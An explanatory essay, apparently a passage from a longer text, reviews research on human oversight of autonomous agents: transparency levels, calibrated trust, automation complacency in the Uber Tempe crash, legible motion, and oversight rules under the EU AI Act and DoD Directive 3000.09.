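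If the pilot hears on the radio that fog will reach the bridge in five minutes, she can see at once from Level 3 that the drone will be too late. With only Level 1, she would have to work out the arrival time herself. If she also knows that the cloud in the west valley has cleared, she can see from Level 2 which assumption is out of date and send the drone by the shorter route.

In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with 30 people who planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. A simulated agent recommended plans, some of them wrong. When the display included more of the model's levels, people were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

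With a neural network policy, Level 2 is the hardest to supply, because the stated reasons may not reflect how the policy reached its decision. The other two levels are easier to check. An engineer can compare the displayed fuel with the tank. She can also check the forecasts, though not the reasons, by counting outcomes: of 100 flights given an 80 per cent chance of a clear photograph, about 80 should produce one.

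### Trust that fits the situation

A person's trust in an agent is *calibrated* when they rely on it as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. *Over-reliance* means following the agent when it is likely to be wrong, and *disuse* means ignoring it when it is likely to be right.

Suppose the drone also identifies vehicles on the ground, and is right 90 per cent of the time in clear air but only 60 per cent in haze. The pilot, looking at the same images, is right 80 per cent of the time in both. If half the images are hazy, she gets these results:

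- always accepting the drone's answer: 75 per cent correct
- always using her own judgement: 80 per cent
- accepting the drone's answer in clear air and using her own judgement in haze: 85 per cent

A pilot who knew only the drone's average accuracy of 75 per cent would sensibly ignore it, and would lose the 5 points it could add. She needs to know when the drone is reliable, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. People can also stop using a system after one bad experience, which is why the developers of Auto GCAS worried so much about false recoveries.

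Trautman (2017), in *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, proposes a minimum standard that a team should never perform worse than either member would alone. Calibrated trust is not enough to meet this standard, because the way a system combines two commands can cause the failure. Many shared controls take a weighted average of the commands, as the X-62A's safety filter does. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, equal weights produce a course straight into it, even though either command alone would have been safe. Giving one member full control at a time avoids this collision but discards the other member's knowledge. Trautman's alternative predicts the person, the machine and the surroundings together, and chooses the most probable joint plan.

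### Why rare interventions go badly

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. The operator then has little practice when the work is hardest.

People's attention suffers first when automation performs steadily. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system managed the engines and occasionally failed. One group's system had constant reliability, which led them to stop checking it, and they caught about a third of its failures. Another group, whose system alternated between high and low reliability, caught about 82 per cent.

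Skills fade as well, though unevenly. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross its path. The safety operator, who had looked at her phone throughout the trip, looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time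 to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it called this operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The operator broke a company rule against using phones, so her conduct was part of the cause. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for poor supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. The crash tells us more about the operator's attention than her skill, since she never had time to show whether she could have steered clear.

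It also shows that the car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. An alert at the first detection would have given her over five seconds. But a car that sounded an alert whenever its software was unsure would also do so for bushes and plastic bags, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

### Seeing the policy and editing it

Even if people need a mental model of the agent, showing them its policy does not always help the team. Rohan Paleja and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who worked with a simulated robot on a building task in the game Minecraft. In a first experiment, explanations made people more aware of what the robot was doing. A second experiment measured how well the team worked with different amounts of information, up to the robot's whole decision tree. Novices did better with some added information, but it could also overload them. Experts did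 worse with explanations than without them. These effects were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The experts apparently understood the task well enough already, so reading the display took time and helped them little.

The 2024 Overcooked study tested whether people would gain more from changing the policy than from looking at it. Fifty people, ten in each condition, played four rounds with an agent in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, the players had to pass items over a barrier. In the other, they could work separately, but cooperation could earn them a higher score for mixed soups.

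| Agent | What happened between rounds | Clear improvement over four rounds in the second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The person edited the tree | Yes |
| Decision tree | The agent retrained for up to five minutes, then the person saw the new tree | Yes |
| Decision tree | The person saw the unchanged tree | No |
| Decision tree | The person saw nothing | No |
| Neural network | The person saw nothing | No |

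Seeing the unchanged tree gave no measurable advantage over seeing nothing, even though the trees had only two or three leaves at the start. In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it. Directability therefore helped these teams more than observability. People who already knew decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 out of 100 but varied widely.

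The neural network still did best overall, although its lead over the edited trees in the second kitchen was not statistically significant. It also started with a large advantage, having scored 295 with a simulated partner in that kitchen, against 171 for the tree. The comparison therefore reflects how hard trees are to train more than the value of transparency. Neither agent had learned to cooperate. Two simple scripted players scored 306 by working separately and 408 by sharing ingredients, and Paleja and colleagues found that none of the human teams came near 408.

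Both experiments used games in which a mistake loses a few points, and a group of ten is small. They are still evidence against the assumption that a readable policy automatically makes a better teammate.

### Better performance or only more satisfaction?

Reviews of experiments have found different effects for different kinds of transparency. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments in which people mostly supervised automation or responded to its proposals. More transparent displays generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. The same year, Max Schemmer and colleagues combined results from studies in which AI advised people on decisions. People did better with explained advice than with no advice, but no better than with the same advice without an explanation.

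A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) covers 106 experiments and effectively tests Trautman's standard. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. Most experiments involved single judgements, such as whether a review is fake, so the results may not carry over to flying with a drone.

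The first review covers many displays of an agent's state and plans, while the other two mainly cover explanations of single answers. This suggests that people gain more from knowing what an agent is about to do than why it chose an answer, but the evidence is indirect because few experiments compare the two kinds of information in the same task.

People don't always prefer the messages that help them perform best, so choosing an agent's messages by user ratings can make it less safe. In a 2015 driving-simulator study by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, 64 people rode in a car that sometimes braked automatically. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, but they drove most safely when they heard both, which also made them more anxious.

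A message can help only if people have time to read it and act on it. A twelve-word sentence takes about three seconds to read, and in that time a car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation after a warning or other prompt, and some took far longer. An explanation given during an emergency therefore competes with the emergency for the driver's attention. Explanations work better in advance. Na Du and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted an automated car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards. Detailed reasons are more useful in training and in debriefing after a drive, when nobody has to steer.

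Workload also grows with the number of agents. If each drone sends a pilot one three-second message every 15 seconds, one drone takes up a fifth of her time and five take up all of it. A display for several agents has to leave out most information, and the designer must decide in advance which changes should interrupt the pilot.

A clear explanation may also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people make decisions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, right or wrong. The misleading concept display in Kenny and colleagues' study had a similar effect.

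### Behaviour that needs no explanation

People carrying a table together watch each other move and rarely explain themselves. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished two ways a robot's motion can help people work with it. A *predictable* motion is the one a person would expect if she knew the robot's goal, so P(motion | goal) is high. A *legible* motion lets her work out the goal early, so P(goal | motion so far) is high.

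When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, the predictable path is a straight line, but for the first half of the movement a watcher cannot tell which cup it leads to. A legible path to the left cup swings out to the left, which makes the goal obvious sooner but takes slightly longer. By braking early and gently, a car can likewise show a pedestrian that it is going to stop.

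Training a policy only for reward does not encourage it to move like this. In *self-play*, an agent practises with copies of itself and may settle on habits that work well with those copies but no person would expect. One remedy is to train it with a partner that behaves like a person. Another is to write down the rules people follow and use those instead.

bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, compared all three. Each of 62 students worked with one agent in a video game, herding three to five virtual cows into a circle. The agents moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

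- The heuristic agent followed rules drawn from human play. It picked the cow at the smallest angle from its own position, as seen from the circle, and if two cows were nearly in line it went to the farther one first.
- The self-play agent learned by practising with other learning agents.
- The human-sensitive agent learned by practising with the heuristic agent.

The team compared each player's choices and paths with recordings of pairs of people in the same game. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to human paths, the heuristic agent scored 0.07 higher than the human-sensitive agent and 0.12 higher than the self-play agent. Its choices of cow were also the most human-like, especially when there were five cows.

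Neither the students' paths nor their overall choices differed significantly between the agent groups. The one exception was with five cows, when students with the human-sensitive agent made less typical choices than those with the heuristic agent. bin Kamruddin and colleagues suggest that these students may have left more decisions to an agent they saw as capable, but they call this speculative.

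The study concludes from its comparable results that learned policies remain viable for teaming. The evidence for this is limited, because "comparable" here means that the students played about as much like people in human pairs with either kind of agent. The published comparison does not cover how fast the teams finished or whether the students could predict their partner. With about 20 students in each group, modest differences could also have gone undetected. The study does show that people can adapt to a partner with unfamiliar habits in a simple task, without any explanation. One practical advantage of the rules is that an engineer can read them, but someone first has to work out what rules people follow, which may be impossible in heavy traffic.

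### What the law demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on the system too much. They must also be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state. These requirements correspond closely to observability and directability. They cover predictability only indirectly, because people need to know what to expect in order to notice unexpected behaviour.

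None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Even then, the oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act do not apply directly to most of the machines that matter here. The Act exempts products covered by the laws listed in Section B of its *Annex I*, which include vehicle and aviation laws, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery there too. The Commission must take the oversight duties into account when it writes certain aviation rules, and must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Drivers of automated cars will depend on the oversight requirements that vehicle regulators adopt.

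In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. According to the Department of War's summary of the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must also show suitable performance under realistic conditions. The directive's text requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

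The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the drone that photographs the bridge unless it carried a weapon, such as a missile, that it could aim and fire by itself. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It requires human judgement about the use of force, but a commander may exercise that judgement before launch, and nobody has to approve each shot.

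It is unclear which version is in force. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a presidential memorandum then ordered a revision by about early September, but it could not establish whether the update it found was the one ordered. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest that is firmly established. Congress may also write the central rule, the duty of human judgement, into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the duty in its draft defence bill in June. The definitions remain in dispute, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

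### Can anyone test human oversight?

Some of these demands are easy to test. An assessor can press a stop button 300 times in different conditions and measure how long the machine takes to reach a safe state. She can also pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Endsley developed this method for pilots, and it measures understanding much better than asking people whether the display was clear.

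"Appropriate" human judgement is harder to test, because the directive does not specify how much time, how much information or what rate of correct refusals is enough. An operator who can describe automation bias in an exam may still stop checking a system that has worked for months. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that produce the bias.

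The most direct test is to create faults and count how many the operator catches. By the zero-failure bound, she would have to catch 300 independent faults in a row to support a miss rate below 1 per cent. If real faults occur once in 1,000 hours, testing at that rate would take 300,000 hours. Inserting a fault every hour shortens the test to 300 hours, but it also keeps the operator unusually alert, so the result will overstate her performance in service.

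Airport security partly addresses this problem with X-ray machines that occasionally insert a fictitious weapon into the image of a real bag during an ordinary shift. Supervisors record whether the screener notices. Inserting faults into a moving car would be dangerous, but a remote-assistance centre could mix recorded scenes, such as a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, into its normal work.
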